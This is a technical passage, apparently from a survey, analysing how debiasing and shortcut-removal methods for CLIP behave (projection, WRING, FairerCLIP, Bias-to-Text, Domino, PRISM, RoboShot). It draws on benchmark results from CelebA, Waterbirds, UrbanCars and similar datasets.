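|---|---|
| None | 0.606 |
| Fixed projection | 0.826 |
| Projection and calibration | 0.877 |
| Bend-VLM, text step only | 0.873 |
| Bend-VLM, image step only | 0.594 |
| Bend-VLM, both steps | 0.837 |

They attribute the increase in racial skew to orthogonalisation in the text step. But the image step is also an orthogonal projection, so projection doesn't necessarily increase the skew. The text step also removes whole prompts, such as "a picture of a man", along with everything those prompts share with other captions.

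Debiasing methods other than projection can also have side effects. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, audited four CLIP models with 374 words and found that debiasing for gender can significantly increase racial bias. One of the four was the model that Berg and colleagues had trained against a gender predictor. Berg and colleagues had measured a 40% drop in racial skew after gender training, so the side effect seems to depend on the queries. It also depends on the measure. For words such as "delinquent" on UTKFace, Berg and colleagues' model lowers MaxSkew for race from 0.451 to 0.434, but raises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes every group's share into account, from 0.114 to 0.158.

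The targeted bias can also rise or fall depending on which photographs are searched. The Bend-VLM paper applies the same text-defined gender projection to the same kind of query in three collections, using ViT-B/16. Gender MaxSkew falls from 0.749 to 0.284 on CelebA but rises from 0.308 to 0.384 on UTKFace, and also rises on FairFace. The edited queries are the same each time, so a user can't tell from the text alone whether the edit will help.

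### Worst-group accuracy

Gerych and colleagues also removed gender from a hair-colour classifier on CelebA. They then grouped the photographs by gender and by three attributes that the edit didn't target. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then the accuracy gap:

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.8 / 17.0 | 87.4 / 1.6 | 86.4 / 5.3 | 85.9 / 5.0 |
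| Projection | 78.9 / 11.9 | 85.1 / 5.1 | 85.3 / 6.4 | 84.6 / 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6 / 9.2 | 85.6 / 4.1 | 85.0 / 8.9 | 85.2 / 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 / 11.7 | 82.7 / 13.5 | 83.3 / 12.8 | 84.2 / 13.5 |

FairerCLIP, the kernel method from the previous section, raises worst-group accuracy for gender the most, and WRING comes second. All three edits lower worst-group accuracy for the other attributes. WRING beats projection by less than a point for age and nose shape, a much smaller advantage than in the searches. For skin tone, projection does better on both measures, with a gap of 6.4 points against WRING's 8.9. The table has no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

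FairerCLIP's wide gaps look worse than they are, because much of the increase appears to come from higher accuracy in the best group. Each gap is probably the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, since adding it to the worst-group accuracy gives a different total for each attribute. If so, the best groups score 96% to 98% with FairerCLIP, compared with 89% to 92% without an edit.

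### Losses on ordinary tasks

WRING causes some large losses of accuracy on the fashion photographs, although Gerych and colleagues say that it consistently maintains accuracy. When WRING removes season using text directions, ViT-B/32's accuracy at retrieving tops falls from 43.8% to 14.1%, compared with 43.2% for projection. When it removes colour using image directions, the LAION-trained model's accuracy falls from 81.3% to 63.2%, compared with 77.1% for projection.

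Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, measured how much the text-defined projection of Chuang and colleagues lowers performance on tasks where gender, age and race mostly don't matter. These results are for ViT-B/16, in per cent. For Flickr photographs, the figure is how often the right match is among the first five retrieved.

| Attribute removed | ImageNet accuracy | Finding a photograph's caption | Finding a caption's photograph |
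|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 96.4 | 85.5 |
| Gender | 65.1 | 94.3 | 86.1 |
| Age | 66.4 | 94.1 | 85.2 |
| Race | 67.0 | 94.1 | 85.8 |

Classification and caption search lose one to three points, while photograph search hardly changes. Rescaling may be part of the reason, if Han's team edited only the text, as the original method does. Classification and caption search compare many edited texts, each amplified by its own factor, whereas photograph search uses one edited text at a time. The pattern is less clear with ViT-B/32, where removing gender lowers both caption and photograph search by 1.1 points.

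Han and colleagues avoid some of this loss by deciding for each query whether to debias it. Their method briefly retrains the query's encoder. It adds a reward for balanced results only if the best match is about as similar to a set of demographic prompts or pictures as to the query. Applying this reward to every query lowers ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%, while applying it selectively gives 70.4%. Most of the improvement over unedited CLIP comes from using a larger CLIP model to guide the retraining, since accuracy is only 68.7% when the guide is the same size. Each query takes 111 milliseconds without the reward and 467 with it, compared with 4.5 for unedited CLIP.

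## Finding and testing a name for the shortcut a model uses

Most of the edits in the earlier sections need a name for the unwanted feature. On Waterbirds and CelebA, researchers already knew the name, while RoboShot and PRISM had a language model guess it from the class names alone. Neither approach shows that a particular classifier uses the feature. Evidence for a name comes in four grades:

1. The name sounds plausible, as "water background" does for waterbirds.
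2. The feature correlates with the classifier's errors.
3. Changing only that feature in an image changes the prediction.
4. Removing the feature repairs the errors.

Plausibility is the weakest test of a shortcut's name because the name would sound just as plausible for a classifier that ignores the feature. Relying on plausibility also misses shortcuts that nobody would guess, such as the watermark in one of the Waterbirds photographs that Lu and colleagues examined.

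### Keywords from captions of the errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, look for names in the images that a classifier gets wrong. Their method, Bias-to-Text, handles one class at a time:

1. Collect the images of that class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Have a captioning model describe each of them.
3. Extract up to 20 common words or short phrases from the captions.
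4. Score each keyword by how much closer it lies to the wrong images than to the right ones.

With $t_a$ for the text embedding of keyword $a$, and $\bar x_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{correct}}$ for the mean CLIP embeddings of the two sets of images, the score is

$$s(a)=t_a\cdot\bar x_{\text{wrong}}-t_a\cdot\bar x_{\text{correct}}=t_a\cdot(\bar x_{\text{wrong}}-\bar x_{\text{correct}})$$

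A word that describes all images in a class equally well, such as "bird", scores about zero. Some published scores exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities, so the scores seem to have been multiplied by 100.

The table lists some of the keywords and the classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the whole class and on the keyword's images. For the last three classes, which come from ImageNet, the classifier is zero-shot CLIP.

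| Class | Accuracy on the class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 86.0 | man | 1.22 | 38.2 |
| Blond hair | 86.0 | player | 0.42 | 27.8 |
| Waterbird | about 75 | forest | 2.12 | 61.5 |
| Landbird | 89.9 | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4 |
| Landbird | 89.9 | surfer | 2.73 | 55.6 |
| Ant | 30.0 | flower | 1.03 | 20.9 |
| Horizontal bar | 70.8 | playground | 5.09 | 9.5 |
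| Stethoscope | 69.1 | baby | 1.23 | 24.4 |

These keywords recover the known spurious attributes of CelebA and Waterbirds and suggest new ones for ImageNet. CLIP tends to mistake ants on flowers for bees, and horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings.

A keyword describes the images that the classifier gets wrong, so it can be the opposite of the feature that the classifier associates with the class. As Kim and colleagues point out, "man" appears as a keyword because the classifier associates blond hair with women. It is less clear which feature the classifier relies on when the keyword is "bamboo forest", another high-scoring keyword for waterbirds. The classifier might treat bamboo as evidence for a landbird, or it might treat the absence of water as evidence against a waterbird. An edit would need different prompts in each case.

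### What a correlation with errors can miss

Kim and colleagues validate the score by showing that it has a correlation of −0.95 with what they call subgroup accuracy. But both measures compare how similar the keyword is to images the classifier got right and to images it got wrong. The score is the difference between the two groups' average similarities, and subgroup accuracy is how well similarity separates the groups. The two measures would agree closely even if the classifier didn't use the feature, so the correlation is less convincing than it sounds.

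A keyword can also score highly just because it accompanies the real shortcut. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of landbirds right on land and 55% on water, and surfers don't affect its predictions. If 90% of the landbird pictures with surfers also show water, its accuracy on them will be 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 95, or 59%. "Surfer" would then look like a shortcut. Comparing pictures of water with and without surfers would rule it out, but only someone who already suspected water would make that comparison. In another experiment, on dogs that mostly appear outdoors in training, the keywords for the errors include "room" and "sleeping". "Sleeping" may be there only because dogs sleep indoors more often.

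Other keywords come from mistakes by the captioning model. For landbirds, "seagull" has a score of 3.10, although a gull is a waterbird. The water background that misled the classifier probably misled the captioning model too. Projecting out "seagull" could remove information about the bird as well as the sea. For wardrobes in photographs from low-income households, the top keyword is "cave", which appears in captions such as the one for a dark wardrobe in Tanzania. There is no cave in that picture, but the keyword is useful because it points to dark, unfamiliar interiors.

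The top keyword for horizontal bars is "swings", the class the model wrongly predicts. Such a keyword can mean that the picture contains both objects or that its label is wrong, as with some bees that ImageNet labels as flies. On ImageNet, the classifier under test and the model that scores the keywords are also both CLIP models, though of different sizes, which gives words for the wrong class an advantage.

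Bias-to-Text can't find a feature that the captions leave out. All five captioning models that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man", "forest" and "beach", so the main names don't depend on one model. But on chest X-rays the default model wrote captions such as "broken nose", and on satellite images it wrote little more than "city from the air". The score can also filter out a real problem. The classifier gets only 44.4% of landbirds right when the caption includes "species in flight", the same as for "ocean", but "species in flight" has a score of −0.92. That low accuracy may be chance, though, if few images have that caption.

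### How often the name is right

Counting correct names requires knowing the right answers, so for *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases. Each has a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and at least one group of images, known in advance, on which the classifier does badly. In some cases the group was rare in training, and in others it had many wrong labels. In the cases most relevant to shortcuts, an attribute correlates with the class, and the classifier fails on images where the two don't match.

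Their method, also called Domino, receives the dataset and the classifier's predictions but not the planted group. It clusters the images by embedding, true class and prediction, so that each cluster tends to contain one type of error. To name a cluster, it chooses the phrase $t$ with the largest value of

$$t\cdot(\bar x_{\text{cluster}}-\bar x_{\text{class}})$$

where $\bar x_{\text{class}}$ is the mean embedding of the cluster's most common class. This is close to the Bias-to-Text score. If the cluster consists of exactly the images of one class that the classifier gets wrong, and $p$ is their share of the class, then

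$$\bar x_{\text{wrong}}-\big(p\,\bar x_{\text{wrong}}+(1-p)\,\bar x_{\text{correct}}\big)=(1-p)(\bar x_{\text{wrong}}-\bar x_{\text{correct}})$$

and both methods rank the same words in the same order. They differ in how they group the images and in where the words come from. Bias-to-Text takes its words from captions, while Domino uses a prepared list, with 10,000 phrases for ordinary photographs.

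Domino found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues counted correct names only for ordinary photographs, and they accepted dictionary synonyms:

| Reason for the errors | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Group rare in training | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Attribute correlated with the class | 41.0% | 55.4% |
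| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The abstract gives a figure of 35% for exact names. That matches the rate for rare groups, but weighting the three rates by the number of test cases gives about 39%. A random choice from thousands of phrases would almost never be right, so the names are informative. For correlated attributes, though, the right name is missing from all ten suggestions 45% of the time.

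For these correlated attributes, the much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted class found the groups better than Domino's clustering did. Bias-to-Text similarly separates the errors of each class before naming them.

The planted attributes come from existing labels, such as CelebA's 40 facial attributes, so each already has a short name. The benchmark therefore can't show how often these methods fail on shortcuts that are hard to put into words. It may also be too strict, because a trained classifier can have failures that nobody planted, and the benchmark doesn't count those when Domino names them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also reports that, in the 886 publicly available test cases, the classifiers do better on some of the planted groups than they do overall. Those aren't error groups, so missing them shouldn't count against Domino.

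Newer studies use stronger language models, but none seems to count exact names on this scale. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and compares its method with Domino and Bias-to-Text. Its main measure is the share of the top retrieved images that belong to the known group, which doesn't check whether the name is correct. Matching groups is also difficult, because one method may report "outdoors" where another reports "street" and "park". *HiBug2* (2025) argues that error groups have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) checks whether its keywords explain a model's errors, and reports better results than earlier methods at finding known groups in datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA. But it works only with concept bottleneck models, the kind that Zeng and colleagues used.

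### High scores for absent features

These naming methods rely on CLIP scoring a word higher when the image shows what the word describes. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested this by comparing images of the same class with and without a given concept, such as one kind of bird with a certain feature visible or hidden. It also used a second class, in which the concept never occurs, for comparison.

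On photographs of birds and historic buildings, CLIP's average scores were almost identical for images with and without the concept. In 40% to 50% of cases, the images without the concept scored higher. Random scores would give 50%, so in these tests CLIP's score depended mostly on the class and hardly at all on whether the concept was visible.

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) describes a related problem in pictures of cats, dogs and cars. CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" gets a high score even for a close-up of a cat's face.

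A high score for "tail" is therefore weak evidence that a classifier's errors are related to tails. Comparing wrong and right images within one class, as Bias-to-Text does, cancels the part of the score that comes from the class, but CLIP could barely detect the bird and building features in that comparison. The results for "forest" and "ocean" suggest that CLIP does better with whole scenes. Someone who finds a small object or body part among the keywords should check by eye that the failing images contain it.

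### Testing a classifier with sentences

A classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings can also take the embedding of a sentence as input. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) uses sentences to test such classifiers on combinations of features for which no photographs are available.

The test is valid only if the classifier treats a sentence as it would treat a matching image. Suppose every image embedding $x$ equals its caption's embedding $y$ plus the same gap vector $g$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then gives

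$$w\cdot x=w\cdot y+w\cdot g$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the last term disappears for a linear classifier trained with a regularised squared loss if $g$ is perpendicular to the image embeddings and the embeddings average to zero in the remaining directions. Weight along $g$ then doesn't help separate the images, so regularisation removes it.

The gap between image and text embeddings is nearly constant when averaged over an object class, but it varies more between single image-caption pairs. On MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the average gap for a class had a length of 0.88 and a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the overall gap, so the part that varies between classes was about 0.30 long. For single pairs, the length was 1.18 and the cosine similarity 0.70, so the varying part was about 0.84 long. A classifier trained on image embeddings to recognise 80 kinds of object had an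 F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, of 67.9 on images and 54.3 on captions. Subtracting the mean image embedding in training and the mean text embedding in testing raised the caption score to 61.7.

To search for errors, Zhang and colleagues choose a list of attributes, combine them into sentences and see which combinations the classifier gets wrong. They compared the predicted accuracies with real ones on Waterbirds and on a set of simple coloured shapes, where the training images contained only orange triangles and green squares:

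| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Landbird on water | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Green triangle | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Orange square | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Pink triangle | 50.4 | 98.6 |
| Red triangle | 56.5 | 99.5 |

The text-based predictions for birds are close. Those for shapes correctly show that the classifier confuses colour with shape, but they also include failures on pink and red triangles that don't occur. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the errors their method correctly identified, because pink was absent from training, but the classifier recognises almost all pink triangles.

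The wording affects the predictions too. With one simple sentence per group, the rank correlation between text and image results was 0.42 on Waterbirds and 0.08 on FairFace. Using more fluent sentences, several phrasings, and probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers raised these correlations to 0.65 and 0.56.

The method also estimates how much a single attribute influences a prediction. Let $A$ be the set of attributes, $F$ a subset that doesn't contain attribute $a$, and $p_c(F)$ the average probability of class $c$ for sentences that mention the attributes in $F$. The influence of $a$ is its Shapley value,

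$$s_c(a)=\sum_{F\subseteq A\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\Big(p_c(F\cup\{a\})-p_c(F)\Big)$$

which averages the effect of adding $a$ to different combinations of the other attributes. Suppose the only attributes are "ocean" and "sunset", and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with "ocean", 0.60 with "sunset" and 0.85 with both. Adding "ocean" raises the probability by 0.30 without a sunset and by 0.25 with one, so its influence is 0.275.

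On Waterbirds, the influence on "waterbird" was 0.31 for "ocean", 0.07 for a natural lake and −0.19 for "bamboo forest". The name "water background" fits both the ocean and the lake, but the ocean's influence was more than four times as large.

This test changes one attribute in a sentence, but the sentence's embedding may change in other ways too. In the toy space from the first section, suppose adding "water" to a sentence moves its embedding along the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A classifier that uses only the bird coordinate ignores the background, but its score would still rise by 0.6 for every unit moved, so the test result would wrongly suggest that it relies on water. Zhang and colleagues also note that texture and orientation are hard to describe in words, which makes them hard to test for with text.

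Their method applies only to classifiers built on an embedding space shared by images and text. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) extends it to other classifiers by training CLIP to imitate the classifier under test, so its results also depend on how close the imitation is. It gets the attribute list from a language model.

### Changing the picture itself

Testing a shortcut by editing the photograph doesn't depend on whether text and images behave alike. Dai and Joshi tested shortcuts this way when they erased backgrounds in the experiment described in the second section. The changes in accuracy they found are stronger evidence than a correlation. A correlation with water could come from the surfers who appear with it, but if an edit removes the water and leaves the surfer in place, the surfer can't have caused the change in accuracy.

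Dai and Joshi erased everything around the bird, including any surfers, so their test supports the name "background" but not the more specific "water". Testing "water" would mean replacing the water and keeping the boats, sky and light. An edit can also introduce a new feature. A bird on a blank background looks unlike an ordinary photograph, and the classifier may react to the blankness or to the edges of the cut-out. Pasting the bird onto another background of the same kind would be a control, since any change in the prediction would then come from the editing.

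An image generator can create a test image from a description, but it may also change features the description doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 images for each group with Stable Diffusion and compared the classifier's results on them with its results on real photographs. The rank correlation was 0.60 on Waterbirds and 0.43 on FairFace, slightly lower than with sentences alone. The generated images came from separate prompts, so they don't show the effect of changing one feature in the same image. Newer generators may follow descriptions more closely.

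Some features are hard to change alone. In a photograph of a face, gender affects hair, clothing and make-up, so an edit that turns a man into a woman changes many features at once. If the prediction changes, any of them could be the cause.

### What a successful repair proves

Kim and colleagues also use their keywords to train better classifiers. CLIP assigns each training image to a group with prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest". Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) then trains a new classifier to do well on its worst group. JTT and CNC, two earlier methods, use a first classifier's behaviour to find the difficult images without naming anything. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

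| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 / 94.9 | 62.6 / 97.3 |
| JTT | 81.5 / 88.1 | 83.8 / 89.3 |
| CNC | 88.8 / 89.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 |
| DRO, groups from keywords | 90.4 / 93.2 | 90.7 / 92.1 |
| DRO, true groups | 90.0 / 93.3 | 89.9 / 91.5 |

The keywords work as well as the true group labels. But CNC comes within about two points on the worst group without naming the shortcut, so most of the gain over ordinary training doesn't require a name. Kim and colleagues took the other methods' results from the CNC paper, so small differences are uncertain.

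A successful repair doesn't confirm every name used in it. When Kim and colleagues added the meaningless group "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.4% for "man" alone. They present this as a strength, since a useless keyword only creates a roughly random group and does no harm. But researchers then have to test each keyword separately to learn which ones are useful.

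The choice of words has more effect when they go straight into CLIP's class prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest":

| Words added to the prompts | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 85.2 | 50.3 / 72.7 |
| Names of the benchmark's groups | 76.7 / 87.0 | 53.7 / 78.0 |
| Keywords with negative scores | 72.9 / 88.0 | 45.4 / 70.8 |
| Keywords with positive scores | 80.0 / 87.2 | 61.7 / 76.9 |

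Keywords with negative scores, used as a control, lower worst-group accuracy, so the gain doesn't come just from having more prompts. The positive keywords work better than the correct group names, probably because "forest", "dock" and "lake" cover more kinds of scene than "land" and "water". But on CelebA the positive list also includes "comedy", "film" and "face", so its 3.8-point gain doesn't show that every word on the list names a shortcut.

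Zhang and colleagues repair a classifier by training it further on sentences about the groups it gets wrong. Accuracy rises from 32.3% to 55.6% for waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% for landbirds on water. But a classifier trained from scratch on the sentences alone reaches 56.4% and 77.5% on these groups. Much of the improvement may come from relearning the task on sentences without the spurious correlation, rather than from correcting a particular shortcut.

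*HiBug2* reports that repairing one error group also improved performance on groups that shared only some of its attributes, such as the same colour or pose. It concludes that error groups with different names aren't necessarily different faults. If repairing "white and sitting" also helps with other white objects, the name may have been too narrow.

A repair can also work poorly when the name is right. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models with and without the concepts known to be spurious. Leaving them out raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.5% to 60.3%, still 28 points below the average of 88.4%. Since CLIP's concept scores overlap, the remaining concepts may still carry information about the background. Training with every concept and then deleting the spurious ones gave 68.3%, though with a spread of about 10 points. On CelebA, the same deletion raised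 worst-group accuracy only from 23.9% to 37.8%. Distinguishing a wrong name from an inadequate repair method requires a test such as the UrbanCars experiment, which uses oracle prompts for the known shortcuts.

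## The UrbanCars test: wrong name or wrong removal?

Mertia and colleagues tested whether text-based edits fail because they use the wrong names for the shortcuts or because the removal itself is faulty. They gave two methods the correct names and measured how much accuracy recovered on UrbanCars, a dataset whose shortcuts are known because its creators planted them.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

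*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images built from cut-out photographs. Each image has a car in the middle, a second object to its right and a scene behind them. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest roads. The urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

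In the training set, 95% of the cars in each class have a matching background and, independently, 95% have a matching object. Of the 4,000 training pictures per class, 3,610 therefore have both a matching background and a matching object, 190 have only a matching object, 190 have only a matching background, and 10 have neither. The test set has equal numbers of each combination.

UrbanCars is designed to show that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50, calculated from the published gaps. The last three rows use group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group and needs shortcut labels.

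| Shortcut labels in training | Training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background only | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Object only | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

With labels for only one shortcut, the network handles that shortcut better and the other one worse. Accuracy on the hardest pictures rises from 28.4% to 75.2% with labels for both.

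Some of this trade-off is arithmetic. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score of the correct class, and the background and the object each add 1.5 if usual or subtract 1.5 if unusual. A picture where only the object is unusual scores 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2. Removing the background lowers this to 0.5, because the usual background no longer offsets the misleading object. If both are unusual, removing the background raises the score from 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1 to 0.5. With fixed weights, the removal can lower the score of these doubly unusual pictures only if it takes away more evidence about the car than about the background.

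Methods that use a model's errors to find shortcuts may find only one of the two. After one pass through the training data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT, which retrains on an early network's errors, reduced reliance on the background when it used errors from after the first pass, and on the object when it used errors from after the second. Each time, reliance on the other shortcut grew.

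Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes and training a separate output layer on each kind of altered picture. Accuracy on the doubly unusual pictures reached 90.8%. The method required knowing the two shortcuts and having outlines to cut along, but it didn't need shortcut labels. Correct names can therefore be very useful when someone can use them to edit the pictures.

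### Correct names for PRISM

Mertia and colleagues left CLIP ViT-L/14 frozen and tested each method with two classifiers: the usual zero-shot classifier, which uses cosine similarity, and a linear head, which is a linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings of the training pictures. The main measure is worst-joint accuracy, the lower of the two classes' accuracies on pictures where both features are unusual.

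The methods include RoboShot and *PRISM*, which both ask a language model for the spurious features, and PRISM-mini, which projects out the listed attributes. For the oracle version, an expert supplied the two true shortcuts. PRISM received descriptions of all eight combinations of car, background and object, while PRISM-mini received only the values of the two attributes. These are worst-joint accuracies:

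| Method | Source of the names | Linear head | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | None | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| RoboShot | Language model | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| PRISM-mini | Oracle prompts | 21.0 | 9.7 |
| PRISM | Language model | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PRISM | Oracle prompts | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| FairerCLIP | User | 8.1 | 58.1 |
| SEMi | None | No change possible | 61.3 |
| Pair-based map | None | 81.2 | 81.2 |

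With a linear head, all three methods that rely on a language model do much worse than leaving the embeddings alone. Correct names recover part of the loss for PRISM and PRISM-mini, but both remain below the 38.7% that the unmodified embeddings reach, so wrong names were only part of the problem. Mertia and colleagues conclude that correct names are necessary for these methods but not sufficient.

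The groups are small. All single-run scores are multiples of 1/62, which fits the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, where the eight groups have 500 test pictures in total. The untreated head gets 24 of 62 pictures right. PRISM gets 2 right with the language model's names and 11 with the correct names, so the wrong names account for 9 of the 22 pictures lost. For PRISM-mini, they account for 6 of 17.

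The untreated score has a 95% interval of about 28% to 51% from sampling error alone. The drop to 2 pictures is far too large to be chance. The gap between 24 pictures and PRISM-mini's 13 with oracle prompts is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two oracle results with the linear head differ by only two pictures.

### What the language model could have guessed

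Mertia and colleagues argue that a language model can guess the background because city cars appear in cities, but can't guess the object because someone pasted it in. This is plausible for the object's placement, since *MiMu* (2025) notes that UrbanCars fixes the position and size of its planted features. But fire hydrants stand in cities and cows in the country, so a language model could well suggest them. The scores also don't show that the language model missed the object. With the cosine classifier, PRISM-mini's language-model list raises accuracy from 13.7% to 27.4% for unusual objects and from 4.0% to 24.2% for unusual backgrounds.

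ImageNet contains a shortcut that would be much harder to guess. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the contact details of carton factories. Nothing about the word "carton" would lead a language model to suggest a watermark. Adding a similar one to the test pictures raised zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points and lowered its overall accuracy by more than four points.

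### What a cosine of 0.58 explains

To explain why correct names weren't enough, Mertia and colleagues compared the text directions for the two shortcuts, after excluding the part that both share with the class, and found a cosine similarity of 0.58. They argue that with so much overlap, removing one direction leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier starts relying on what remains.

Removing the background direction leaves $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the object direction, but it would leave all of it if the two were perpendicular, so overlap reduces the remainder. The argument also fails when a method removes both directions. Orthogonal projection deletes everything in their span, whatever the angle between them, and the oracle prompts gave PRISM-mini the values of both attributes. A remainder is more plausible with PRISM, because its learned matrix doesn't have to delete a direction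 completely.

The results don't look like whac-a-mole either, in which accuracy improves for one shortcut and gets worse for the other. With a linear head, PRISM's language-model names lower accuracy for unusual backgrounds from 68.6% to 32.3% and for unusual objects from 65.3% to 33.1%. With the correct names, both accuracies are still about 20 points below those of the untreated head. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, every method with labels for only one shortcut still improved accuracy on pictures where both the background and the object were unusual.

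Mertia and colleagues' other explanation, that removal also destroys information about the class, fits better. Two text directions with a cosine of 0.58 probably share a general contrast between city and country. The class prompts may share it too, because the oracle prompts also describe the cars badly. Seven of the eight published examples call them an "urban car" or a "country car" instead of naming a body type. The eighth describes an urban car as a "sleek black SUV", but UrbanCars puts SUVs in the country class.

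This could mislead PRISM in particular, because its loss function pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same setting. If the text embeddings of "urban car" and "country car" differ mainly in their associations with cities and farms, the matrix will preserve the contrast it should remove. The untreated cosine classifier behaves as though the class prompts had this problem. It gets 50% of the pictures right overall and none in the worst joint group, as it would if it classified by scenery. Rerunning the test with "sedan or hatchback" and "pickup, van or SUV" as the class names would show how much of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the original names.

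The text directions may also differ from the directions along which the pictures vary. The figure of 0.58 compares text with text, so it doesn't show whether they do. By the formula for residual leakage, even a modest mismatch would leave much of the shortcut in place. A useful control would be to project out the two shortcut directions measured from labelled pictures. If accuracy rose well above 38.7%, the problem would be in how the names were translated into directions. Otherwise, the problem would be projection itself.

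### The verdict depends on the classifier

With the cosine classifier, PRISM gains 30.7 points over the untreated embeddings when given oracle prompts, but only 1.6 with the language model's names, so most of the gain comes from having the correct names. PRISM was also designed for this use, as an edit to a zero-shot classifier. The linear head scores 38.7% on untreated embeddings, but it learns from 8,000 labelled pictures, so someone who has only class names couldn't train it.

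A low score with the linear head doesn't prove that the edited embeddings are poor. The cosine classifier is also linear, so a head trained on PRISM's oracle embeddings could have learned the same rule and scored 30.7% instead of 17.7%. It didn't, probably because whatever remains of the shortcuts helps classify over 90% of the training pictures. The linear head is the stricter test because it can pick up traces that a fixed classifier ignores.

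FairerCLIP, a kernel method that the user tells what the shortcuts are, is the extreme case. It reaches 58.1% with the cosine classifier, and 81.3% overall. A linear head on its embeddings scores 8.1%, and 50.8% overall, which is close to guessing. The cosine result shows that naming both shortcuts can be enough, at least for a method that also learns from images. The oracle experiment covered only PRISM and PRISM-mini, so it provides little evidence about other ways of removing a named feature, such as calibration, or about how RoboShot would do with better lists.

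### One shortcut at a time

Mertia and colleagues also tested the methods on datasets with a single shortcut. BAR has pictures of six actions, usually in their typical settings. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify a person's age, which is correlated with a demographic feature. The percentages in the headings are the shares of training pictures that break the correlation. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy with the cosine classifier, then with a linear head.

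| Method | BAR, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% | Waterbirds, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74.7 / 70.4 | 37.6 / 78.0 | 39.6 / 73.7 |
| RoboShot | 0.0 / 54.9 | 2.8 / 56.0 | 41.9 / 63.6 |
| PRISM-mini | 74.7 / 57.8 | 39.2 / 57.2 | 53.4 / 70.6 |
| PRISM | 76.1 / 81.7 | 87.6 / 83.2 | 67.9 / 64.8 |
| FairerCLIP | 59.2 / 16.8 | 38.0 / 42.4 | 77.4 / 60.9 |
| Pair-based map | 87.8 / 83.1 | 88.0 / 84.0 | 82.0 / 80.0 |

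PRISM helps in five of the six comparisons, and by 50 points on BFFHQ with the cosine classifier, so its failure on UrbanCars is not typical of its performance with one shortcut. PRISM-mini never lowers the cosine classifier's scores but always lowers the linear head's. Projection can therefore hurt more than it helps when there is only one shortcut to name.

RoboShot helps only on Waterbirds with the cosine classifier, where it gains two points. On BAR, its overall accuracy drops from 96% to 24%. BAR has six classes, so RoboShot compares 15 pairs of classes, which gives it many directions to remove. But BFFHQ has only two classes, and RoboShot's overall accuracy still falls below 50% there.

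A different team, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), got better results from RoboShot. In *SEM*, they tested it alongside PRISM and two versions of their own method, SEMi and SEMbi. The results are worst-group accuracies with the cosine classifier, and those for ResNet-50 come from the paper's supplement.

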